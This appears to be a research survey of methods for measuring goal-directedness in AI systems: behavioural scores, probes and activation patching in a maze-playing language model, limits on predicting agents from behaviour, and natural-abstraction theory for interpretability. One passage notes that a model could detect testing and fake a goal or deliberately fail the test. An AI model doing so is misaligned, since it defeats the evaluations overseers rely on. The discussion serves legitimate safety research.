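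By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would find a new policy if the environment changed, but a frozen policy generally would not adapt. In an informal test of this kind, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, and the trained agent ignored it.

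An observer can use this definition to tell the charger from the corner, but only if they can intervene in the world and let the system find out about it. MacDermott and colleagues add that somebody must also label certain variables as mechanisms, the settings that govern how other variables behave. They show that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example with these labels and none without them, although the causal structure is essentially the same. The method also gives only a yes or no answer. They suggest that computing MEG under interventions might combine the strengths of both methods, but leave that to future work. For the robot, this would mean scoring its behaviour with the charger in several different places. If its score for the charger fell sharply while its score for the corner stayed about the same, the developers could conclude that it was pursuing the corner rather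 than the charger.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do without a specific goal and compare two ways of generating policies. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is close to optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the probability of getting it in the second way divided by the probability of getting it in the first. (They describe this as similar to a simplified version of a definition by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.)

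The mouse, for example, can follow one of four fixed rules: go left, go right, go towards the cheese or go away from it. Choosing a rule at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If the reward depends only on getting the cheese, half of all reward functions favour going towards it and half favour going away, so each of these two rules scores (1/2) / (1/4) = 2 and the others score 0. If the reward depended on the mouse's position instead, always going left would score 2.

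So the observer has to supply a view of what goals are typically like. Xu and Rivera also consider sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, because an agent with such a reward has to look further ahead. In practice, they train a classifier to guess how a policy was made. If the classifier assigns probability p to the goal-directed method, the score is p / (1 − p). They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and filled in random policies for the rest. The classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put, which optimal policies tend not to do. They then tried the method on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, with a classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. As a stand-in for sparse reward, they trained the model on one token (a word or part of a word) in each sequence. That analogy is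 loose, and they call the results preliminary.

### Ability and effort in language models

A system can also miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier work, including MEG, often equated goal-directedness with performance on a task, and that performance arguably reveals more about capability. (Everitt is also one of the four authors of the MEG paper.) They ask how far a model uses the abilities it has:

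GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result available to something with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly.

The difficult part is estimating R*. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error of around 10%. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only for the height of one block and record its error. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add errors of that size to the real heights, choose the two blocks that seem tallest and record the height of the resulting tower. The simulated towers show how well the model should do if it measures as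 carefully in the main task as it did in the separate test.

For example, with four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17 cm. Suppose the model's measuring errors would limit its towers to an average of 16.8 cm, but they actually average 16.2 cm. Its score is then 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67, which means that it left about a third of its ability unused.

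In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four and five blocks and running each task 30 times. In the second task, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, they had to build those towers while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all these demands.

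No model was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the tower. They therefore received lower goal-directedness scores despite their greater ability.

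The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks involving block towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

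The models' worse performance on the full task was not mainly due to having more text to keep track of. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally still did better than on the full task. Transcripts also showed that the models nearly always saw how the subtasks fit together, though on three of the tasks the researchers had to hint to the models that their first arrangement might not be the best.

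The measure covers only goals that somebody has put in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with patient measuring. A model that stops early for that reason is pursuing another goal, but it just gets a low score. The goals that nobody assigned matter most for alignment. MEG can search for those, but the MEG paper tests it only in a small grid. The formula for language models is also much simpler than MEG and uses none of its theorems. The theory mainly contributed the question of how to measure goal-directedness, along with some care about what counts as an answer.

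Developers could already use such scores to track successive models. Everitt and colleagues suggest doing so because many of the dangers people worry about require excessive goal-directedness. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to raise its score, which would make the measure subject to Goodhart's law.

### Successors in 2026

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in mazes up to 15 squares wide and compared its moves with the shortest route to a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. This could mean that it pursued the goal less strongly or just that the problem was harder. So they also rotated, reflected and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal, which leaves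 the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout.

They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them 67% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than without the key (71% against 76%). A weak goal of collecting keys could explain these detours, but so could an assumption that a key must be there for a reason, which the prompt may have encouraged by explaining what keys were for.

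Others are turning the idea into a scale for regulators and risk managers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to characterise AI agents, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, whose definition of intentionality draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Part of the test examines whether a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to divert it. At level 0 a system only reacts, at level 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period. The levels are meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk, so the measurement has a clear user and a decision to inform, which MEG still lacks.

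A system that detects that it is being tested could defeat any of these methods. Arghal and colleagues point out that a model with the wrong goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when that served its goal. MEG would then give it a high score for the goal it was pretending to have. This is one reason they also examined the model's internal activations.

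## Looking for goals inside neural networks

One reason to look beyond behaviour is that a system can fake a goal during tests. Another is that a system that cannot reach a goal looks a lot like one that isn't trying to.

Arghal and colleagues ran into this second problem while planning their maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B. At first they covered most of each maze with fog, which cleared as the model moved. The model bumped into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more powerful model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Both wrote almost exclusively about their next move and hardly ever about earlier ones. The researchers could not tell from the moves alone whether the models lacked the ability or the goal. They suspected that the models had not been trained on similar problems and decided to show them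 the whole maze instead.

### What behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on what a system's behaviour reveals, even under generous assumptions. They assume that the system has a world model, meaning information from which it can predict the effects of its actions, and that its predictions are correct in the environment where people observe it. They also assume that the system always takes the action it expects to work best, and that the observer knows what it is trying to achieve. The observer then has to predict what the system will do when something in the environment changes.

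In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of the patients have a particular blood pressure. Among them, B cures everyone and A cures half. Among the rest, each treatment cures one in three. The AI and the observer both know all this. Now suppose a second drug brings every patient to the first group's blood pressure.

The data do not settle whether the AI will choose A or B, though the observer might expect B. Nobody has seen the other three fifths of the patients at this blood pressure, so the AI could hold different beliefs about them. In one possible world model, B would now cure two thirds of them and A none, so B cures 80% of all patients and A cures 20%. In another, A would cure all of them and B none, so A cures 80% of all patients and B cures 40%. Both world models fit every observation so far, but they lead to opposite choices.

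In the first group, B cures 40% of all patients and A cures 20%, so B leads by 0.2. The remaining 60% of patients could raise or lower that lead by as much as 0.6, so the AI's preference for B could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in general, an observer can rule out a treatment only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. For that to happen with these cure rates, the first group would have to contain more than two thirds of the patients. Prediction therefore works best when the new conditions were already common in the old data.

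If the AI learns only that blood pressure will work differently at the next hospital, but not how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision it might make there. Some of the AI's beliefs also stay hidden however long people watch it. For example, whatever it decides, it may believe that each patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group, which is one common test of fairness.

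The range for B widens when the goal is uncertain too. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which matches the doctors' marker at least 90% of the time when the marker indicates health. The range is then −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the marker, the range covers every possible value.

These theorems limit what people can predict without further tests. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing behaviour in several environments narrows the range, and they cite work that derives a world model from an agent's success across multiple environments. In a gradual transition, developers could give the second drug to a few patients and see what the AI prescribes. The limits matter most when such a trial would be too dangerous, because developers then need evidence other than behaviour, and the obvious place to look is inside the system.

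### A definition as a search target

With a definition of a goal, interpretability researchers would know what they are looking for and have a criterion for deciding whether they have found it.

For example, suppose researchers examine the network that controls the robot and find that some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) track the charger's position. If a goal is just information about a desirable object, they have found one. Under a stricter definition, a goal is something the system uses to choose between actions, so they would also need to test whether the robot uses this information that way. They could change those activations to represent the charger as being in the top right square, and see whether the robot drives there.

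*High-level interpretability*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, proposes to clarify what an objective is before designing a way to detect one. It starts from the idea that agentic AI systems probably have internal objectives, which they use to select actions by making predictions about them. *Trying to isolate objectives* describes an early search for the structure behind a reinforcement-learning model's objective, and states at the start that the general approach was not thought out well enough.

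MacDermott and colleagues also see advantages in looking inside a network. If researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm it has learned, they might find out which variables its goals concern, and the answer might still hold in unfamiliar situations. In 2024, however, the group judged behavioural methods more practical for the time being.

### A map in the activations

Arghal and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in their 2026 study at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of an entire maze and asked for one move at a time. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze with no circular routes. They generated ten mazes for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times in each maze.

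The model's moves matched an optimal policy 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor, but about a third of its moves were wrong in the densest mazes. It also made detours to useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associated keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

They then trained probes, which are small models that read a given piece of information from a network's activations. They recorded activations at three layers of the network, just before the model started its written reasoning and just after it finished. Each probe received activations and the coordinates of one square, and labeled the square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square gave a map of the maze.

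A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units labelled around 70% of the squares correctly, and 75.7% in 11-by-11 mazes. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, labelled 39.1% correctly in the same mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the network stores the map in a nonlinear form. The gap may also come from the larger probe's own computation, since a more powerful probe can compute things that the network never does.

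The probe correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on maze size, but the map was blurry because the probe also gave nearby squares the same label. Its top prediction for the position of the goal or the model was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes. The probe was much less accurate for walls.

After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. But another probe's estimate of the distance to the goal improved, with the average error falling from 3.2 steps to 2.7.

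### Judging moves by the model's own map

A map of this kind can help determine whether a model fails because it lacks the ability or because it lacks the goal. If the map places the goal two squares to the left of its real position, a move to the left may be wrong in the real maze but right on the map. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were right on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map, which suggests that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than from the lack of a goal.

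This is a good idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. The real maze predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every maze size and at all but one wall density. Most moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered. Some moves will also look sensible on a faulty map by luck, so it would be useful to compare the decoded map with one that has random errors of the same size.

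When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But part of the increase is automatic, because a longer list of candidates makes more moves count as right.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the model's plans from its activations. A decoder had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for random guessing. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning worked better, giving the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers suggest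 that reasoning shifts the network from a broad picture of the route towards the next step.

However, a decoder can beat random guessing without reading any plan if it has learned that routes through a maze often continue in the same direction for several squares. The decoder also missed the first move a third of the time at the end of the model's reasoning, when the model has almost always settled on that move. A probe's failure to find something therefore doesn't show that the network lacks it.

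### Whether the network uses the map

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. An accurate record of the charger might be a by-product of processing the camera image, and the robot could head for the corner without using it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes the general point and lists methods that test more directly whether a network uses information, by removing or changing it.

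Arghal and colleagues tried one such method, activation patching, in which researchers run a network on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the other and see whether the output changes. The team made pairs of 7 by 7 mazes that differed in the position of either the model or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the model had moved correctly in each maze and no move was correct in both. They then copied activations one layer at a time, including at the points where they had used probes to decode the map. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

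The move did change when Arghal and colleagues copied the activations at every layer at once, either for the text of the maze or for the last token before the answer. But these experiments reveal little about how the network gets from the maze to the answer, because replacing everything it has computed about the maze is not very different from showing it the other maze, and doing the same just before the answer is close to replacing the answer. The researchers conclude that the information is spread across layers and describe the causal link as an open challenge.

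The study found a map and traces of a plan inside the model, but it did not show that the map guides the model's moves. The probes also had no label for keys, so the internal evidence cannot explain why the model went after useless keys, which was the only behaviour in the study that hinted at a second goal.

A positive patching result would need careful checks as well. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention push a network into internal states that it would not normally reach. These states are sometimes harmless, but they can also activate hidden circuits and make a hypothesis seem true when it is false in normal operation. Under the criteria in the 2026 work on world models, a changed output is not enough. The edit should start the intended course of events, and its effects should differ from those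 of random edits and edits towards the wrong target. Editing the robot's record of the charger's position should therefore lead it all the way to the new position, and an equally large random edit should not.

### What formal theory contributed

Arghal and colleagues made little use of formal theory in the maze study. They used a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the best moves and ordinary machine-learning methods for everything else. They cite MEG and the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved as background, but none of their measurements depends on a theorem about goals. The theory mainly gave them a reason to look inside the model. Their most original step, judging the moves by the decoded map, also matches the theory's separation of an agent's world model from the world itself.

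MacDermott and colleagues planned to measure how goal-directed a network is towards utility functions that take its own hidden states as input, but no such application seems to have appeared by October 2026. In preliminary tests, a classifier that Xu and Rivera trained on a language model's activations was over 70% accurate at recognising one type of training, in which a dense loss gives the model frequent feedback. But recognising how a model was trained falls short of identifying its goals.

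A 15 by 15 maze has at most 225 positions, so researchers could carry out the plan with fairly little compute by recording GPT-OSS-20B's hidden state for each position and calculating MEG. But the plan is still incomplete. Before the model starts reasoning, its hidden state depends only on the maze in the prompt. If every position produces a different hidden state, a flexible enough utility function of hidden states can copy any utility function of positions. Calculating MEG from hidden states would then give the same score as calculating it from behaviour.

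Another flaw of hidden states taken after the reasoning is that they partly encode the chosen move, so the score could be high just because a utility function rewarded the model's own actions.

Researchers could avoid the first of these problems by allowing only simple functions of the hidden state, such as those a linear probe can read. A high score would then mean that the network represents, in a simple form, a goal that predicts the model's behaviour. Researchers would still need an intervention to show that the network uses that goal. A theory of goals could help by specifying which functions count as simple and which interventions count as a fair test. Neither MEG nor the maze study does this yet.

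### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better tools would settle the matter. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure depends on choices that the system does not determine.

One of these choices is how specific the goal should be. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Observers can always add another detail to the description, and they have no formula for deciding when to stop.

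The observer also has to choose how to treat other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for one piece of cheese and move at the same time. The best move for each depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual single-agent calculation does not apply. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the observer has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating.

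They also don't think that looking inside a system removes these choices. Different networks could pursue the same goal through different internal states. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may successfully search for cheese but represent it only as something yellow. They cite research on mice whose brains track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. A search for the goal itself in such a brain could fail even though the mouse behaves purposefully.

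Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, although they acknowledge that the choice of classifier may have affected the result.

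The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that goals can be hard to read from raw weights. A network's weights determine what it does with any input, so if the two tasks require different answers, running a network on a few examples would show which task it had learned. The information must therefore be in the weights, and the classifier failed to extract it. This failure is weaker evidence against probes that read activations, which tend to be closer to what the network is computing, and it is no evidence about whether the goals exist.

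Their argument about choices is stronger. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how an agent would weigh the prospect of human override, addresses the related worry that goals are only a matter of interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a list of candidate goals. This is true, but it concedes that the measure is relative. For safety, the important question is whether a relative measure can still support a decision.

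Developers can often predict what a robot will do without settling what it really wants. Suppose a robot goes to a charger in the corner of a room. The developers need to know where it will go if somebody moves the charger, and they can compare how well "it wants the charger" and "it wants the corner" predict this. Whether it wants this charger or any charger matters only if the two descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation and somebody would care about the difference. The developers can then test that situation, if it is safe to do so.

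A relative measure is less suitable as a pass mark, because a company that chooses its own variables and candidate goals could choose ones that give its model a low score. For example, it could measure a recommendation system's effect on what time of day people log in, and ignore its effect on what they like. A regulator would have to fix the variables before the test. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about other agents also applies in practice, because a measure designed for a single agent may predict poorly once several systems respond to one another.

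Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They propose watching AI agents interact in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They accept that the results depend on how closely a simulation resembles real use, and that real use keeps changing. Evidence from simulations is still behavioural, so the limits proved by Bellot and colleagues apply to it too. Two world models may both fit a system's behaviour in every simulation, yet lead to opposite choices outside the simulations.

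Internal evidence would therefore still be useful, even if it only ruled out one of the two world models. But to get it, researchers have to know what to look for. Arghal and colleagues could train their probes on walls, open floor and a goal square because they had built their mazes from those parts. A network that has learned from most of what people have written may not divide the world into the parts its developers would choose.

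## Defining abstraction so that a network's concepts can be identified

Arghal and colleagues had to supply labels for what their probes should detect. The standard interpretability tool for language models that works without labels is the sparse autoencoder. As Kirchner (2026) explains in *Elementary condensation*, it learns a large set of directions in a network's activations, only a few of which are active for any given input. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it represents something meaningful, such as "this text is about cooking" or "a bracket is still open".

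The result is a long list of features, and researchers must decide which are the network's own concepts and which are products of the method. A sparse autoencoder often splits one concept into many features, and another tool applied to the same activations will give a different list. Even a correct list might not match the concepts people use. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) treats concept extraction as identifying the process that generated the data, and argues that anyone who uses extracted concepts to steer a model or make it forget something needs to know what guarantees come with those concepts.

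Wentworth, who argued that alignment needs true names, wants to work out which concepts the structure of the world favours, so that researchers know what to expect in a network before they examine it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In this sense, an abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to move it needs only about six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more if the lid is loose.

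In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth explains his natural abstraction hypothesis, which consists of three claims. The first is that little of the information about any small region of the world reaches regions far away, and that good abstractions mostly consist of the information that does. The second is that many different kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions, and the third is that these are mostly the ones people already use.

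Some of these claims could be true and others false. The world might have natural summaries that neural networks don't learn, or networks might learn the same summaries as one another but different ones from people.

Wentworth's mathematics is mainly about the world. His telephone theorem applies to any universe where, as in ours, things directly affect only their neighbours. Information therefore travels in steps, as in the children's game of telephone, and noise gradually wipes out whatever the steps do not preserve almost perfectly, so that only perfectly conserved information still matters at a great distance.

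He relies more on observation for the claims about learners. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, so there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort such pictures into apples and everything else. A child who learned "apple" purely by elimination would need a label for every possible picture. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must have a short list of likely concepts before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share such a list, but they might share it because their brains are alike, and a neural network is built differently.

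### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) define the latents they expect different minds to share.

An example of Kirchner's shows how the definition works. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. A machine then prints several words, choosing each one independently from the two words for that topic (cat and dog, or hammer and saw). If X₁ and X₂ are the first two words and Λ is the topic, then Λ meets two conditions:

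Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Mediation means that the parts are independent given the latent. Someone who knows that the topic is tools learns nothing more about the second word from seeing the first. Redundancy means that each part alone is enough to recover the latent, and here either word is enough to identify the topic. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The first word itself satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because someone who sees that the second word is "saw" can't tell whether the first was "saw" or "hammer".

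Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose the machine takes each word from the wrong topic one time in ten. Every pair of words is now possible, so the two words share nothing that can be determined with certainty from either one alone, and no exact natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow errors, which they measure in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between the parts once the latent is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. For this machine, seeing one word leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the topic, so the topic is a poor approximation of a natural latent.

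Larger parts can help, as in the case of a die of unknown bias that somebody rolls 1,000 times. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates. But a single roll reveals very little about it, so redundancy fails badly if each roll counts as a part. Wentworth and Lorell instead treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other. If the true chance of a six is 1/6, an estimate from 500 rolls has a standard error of

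√( (1/6)(5/6) / 500 ) ≈ 0.017.

One half might contain 80 sixes and the other 88, which gives estimates of 0.160 and 0.176. Either half therefore gives nearly the same bias, and the bias is approximately a natural latent. More precisely, the two halves share the bias only to within a few hundredths.

Temperature works the same way. Any reasonably large chunk of a gas in equilibrium has the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent given that temperature.

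### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

The main theorem of Wentworth and Lorell concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a model of the same world. It assumes that they divide some of their observations into the same two parts, that they agree on the probability of every combination of outcomes, and that each agent's latent mediates between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

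Suppose first that Alice's latent is natural, like the topic in the example. Given any value of Bob's latent, the two words are independent, because his latent mediates between them. But the topic inferred from the first word always equals the topic inferred from the second, in Bob's model as well as Alice's, since the two models agree about the observations. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the topic is fixed once Bob's latent is. Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's.

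Now suppose Alice has the guarantee. Under the assumptions, Bob could use the first word itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of the first word. He could instead use the second word, so her latent must also be a function of that. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Small errors weaken the result only slightly. If Bob's latent mediates with an error of at most ε and Alice's latent has redundancy errors of at most δ, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, nearly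 all of it from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04, so the bound is loose but still informative.

For interpretability, Alice would be the developer and Bob the network. Developers could check whether their own concept of the charger's position is natural over, say, the robot's camera images from two different moments. If it is, any network that makes the same predictions about those images as the developers, and has a latent that explains the connection between the images, must contain the charger's position in some form. The developers can be sure of this without knowing how the network works.

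The theorem's assumptions are demanding. A system that understands the world better than people do will make different predictions about at least some things. The choice of parts also matters, since a chunk of gas containing a single molecule does not reveal the temperature. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but the function that recovers it can be arbitrarily hard to compute, so a probe may be unable to read it.

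### Retargeting the search

If researchers could find a network's concepts, they could use them to direct the network as well as inspect them. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". He assumes that the system represents natural abstractions and chooses actions using a general search process, a part of the network that can search for ways to reach whatever target it is given. Developers would first find the internal concept that corresponds to what they want, such as the user's intention. They would then find the search process and rewire it to use this concept as its target.

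The robot's network might contain a route planner with the bottom right corner as its destination. The developers would replace that destination with the network's own representation of the charger. Because they would set the goal directly, they would not have to design training that rules out every wrong goal.

Developers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He expects that developers would have to repeat it during training, before a half-formed search could do harm, and that they would need experiments to find out which targets a network can express. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier than "human values". In a gradual transition, developers could run those experiments on weaker systems and check what a retargeted search actually optimizes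 for.

*The pointer resolution problem* objects that a network may have only very fuzzy concepts of the things people care about. A fuzzy concept is a risky target for a powerful search because of Goodhart's law.

Readers of Wentworth's post mostly disputed the other assumption, that there is a general search to retarget. One cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts for judging who is winning. Changing its goal to having as many pawns as possible would make those shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames useless. Training favours efficiency, so a trained network might also consist largely of shortcuts for its original goal.

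Wentworth replied that a system can generate shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination, which helps wherever the destination is. He also pointed out that people retarget their own search all the time, and listed a colleague's recent tasks, which ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas. His main critic accepted that a trained system could have such a design, but still expected search to play a minor part in most trained systems.

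The maze study has not yet shown a convenient place to make the change. Copying a single layer's activations never changed GPT-OSS-20B's move, so if the model has a slot for its destination, that slot does not seem to be in any one layer.

### Many concepts at once

A natural latent captures what all the parts have in common, but most concepts apply to only some parts. For example, a whole document has a topic, each paragraph has a subject, and each word has a meaning. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers concepts at all of these levels together.

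*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions, and the goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Condensation therefore favors a library that stores shared information once, under exactly the questions it bears on, whereas ordinary compression would produce a single dense volume that the clerk has to unpack in full for even the smallest question.

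If Kirchner's machine prints three words, they contain 4 bits of information in total, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word within the topic. The best library files the topic under all three words and each choice under its own word. A guest who asks about the first two words then receives 3 bits, the fewest possible. If the library files each word whole, the same guest receives 4 bits, because both entries include the topic. The guest also receives 4 bits if the topic is filed under only the second and third words, because the entry for the first word has to repeat it.

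Eisenstat proved that if two libraries both come close to the minimum cost for every set of questions, they must approximately correspond. The concepts filed under given tags in one library can be reconstructed from those filed under the same tags, or wider sets of tags, in the other. If the only shared information is a single latent such as the topic, the result reduces to the agreement between natural latents.

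The theory's supporters acknowledge that it has gaps. Demski notes that a near-perfect library does not always exist, that the theory ignores the cost of computation, and that the clerk's rule for fetching notebooks is artificial even though the results depend on it. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) discusses a picture of a tree in which one concept might give the position of the whole tree and another the shape of a branch. The theorem separates the two cleanly if an observer can work out the tree's position without looking at the branch, which is easy when the branch is tiny. In scenes with important detail at every size, Eisenstat expects a looser relationship, in which a few concepts in one scheme together determine one in the other. A researcher looking for a "tree" concept might then find three features that together determine the tree's position, but no single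 feature that means "tree".

### A test on GPT-2

Eisenstat's paper defines what makes a set of concepts good but doesn't give a procedure for finding one. Kirchner wrote a program to compute the score, which apparently no one had done before, and used it to compare interpretability tools.

Kirchner ran 50,000 short stretches of text through a language model and recorded its activations at the last word of each. Kirchner then used three methods to divide the activations into features: a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (PCA), and random directions as a control. PCA is a long-established statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Kirchner converted each feature into a yes-or-no concept and assigned it to the word positions with which it had mutual information. The score was the number of bits these concepts saved compared with storing every word separately.

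On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. It did best when each concept was "on" 15% of the time, which was how often the planted concepts occurred. On the openings of simple children's stories, it again beat PCA, which beat the random directions. This held for both a tiny model and GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The autoencoder's top feature detected "once upon a time there was a", while PCA's detected whether the last word was a function word.

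The order reversed, with PCA ahead of the sparse autoencoder, when Kirchner gave GPT-2 small five random words from a pool of 50, followed by the first word again. The model should continue with the second word, and did so 75% of the time. To do this, it has to recognise which of the 50 words was repeated, which takes 5.6 bits of information. Both methods were limited to four concepts. The sparse autoencoder's concepts were individual words ("the first word is gym", "the first word is pen"). Each was true about 2% of the time, so all four together carried less than 0.6 bits. PCA's concepts were vague groupings that each covered about 20% of the words, and four of these can carry up to 2.9 bits.

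This result is useful for the problem of too many features, because the score penalised the sparse autoencoder for splitting one concept with 50 values into many yes-or-no features. Interpretability researchers could use such a score to choose a tool for each part of a network, whether or not the agreement theorem is true. This is one of the few cases so far in which a theory of this kind has produced something its users could try immediately.

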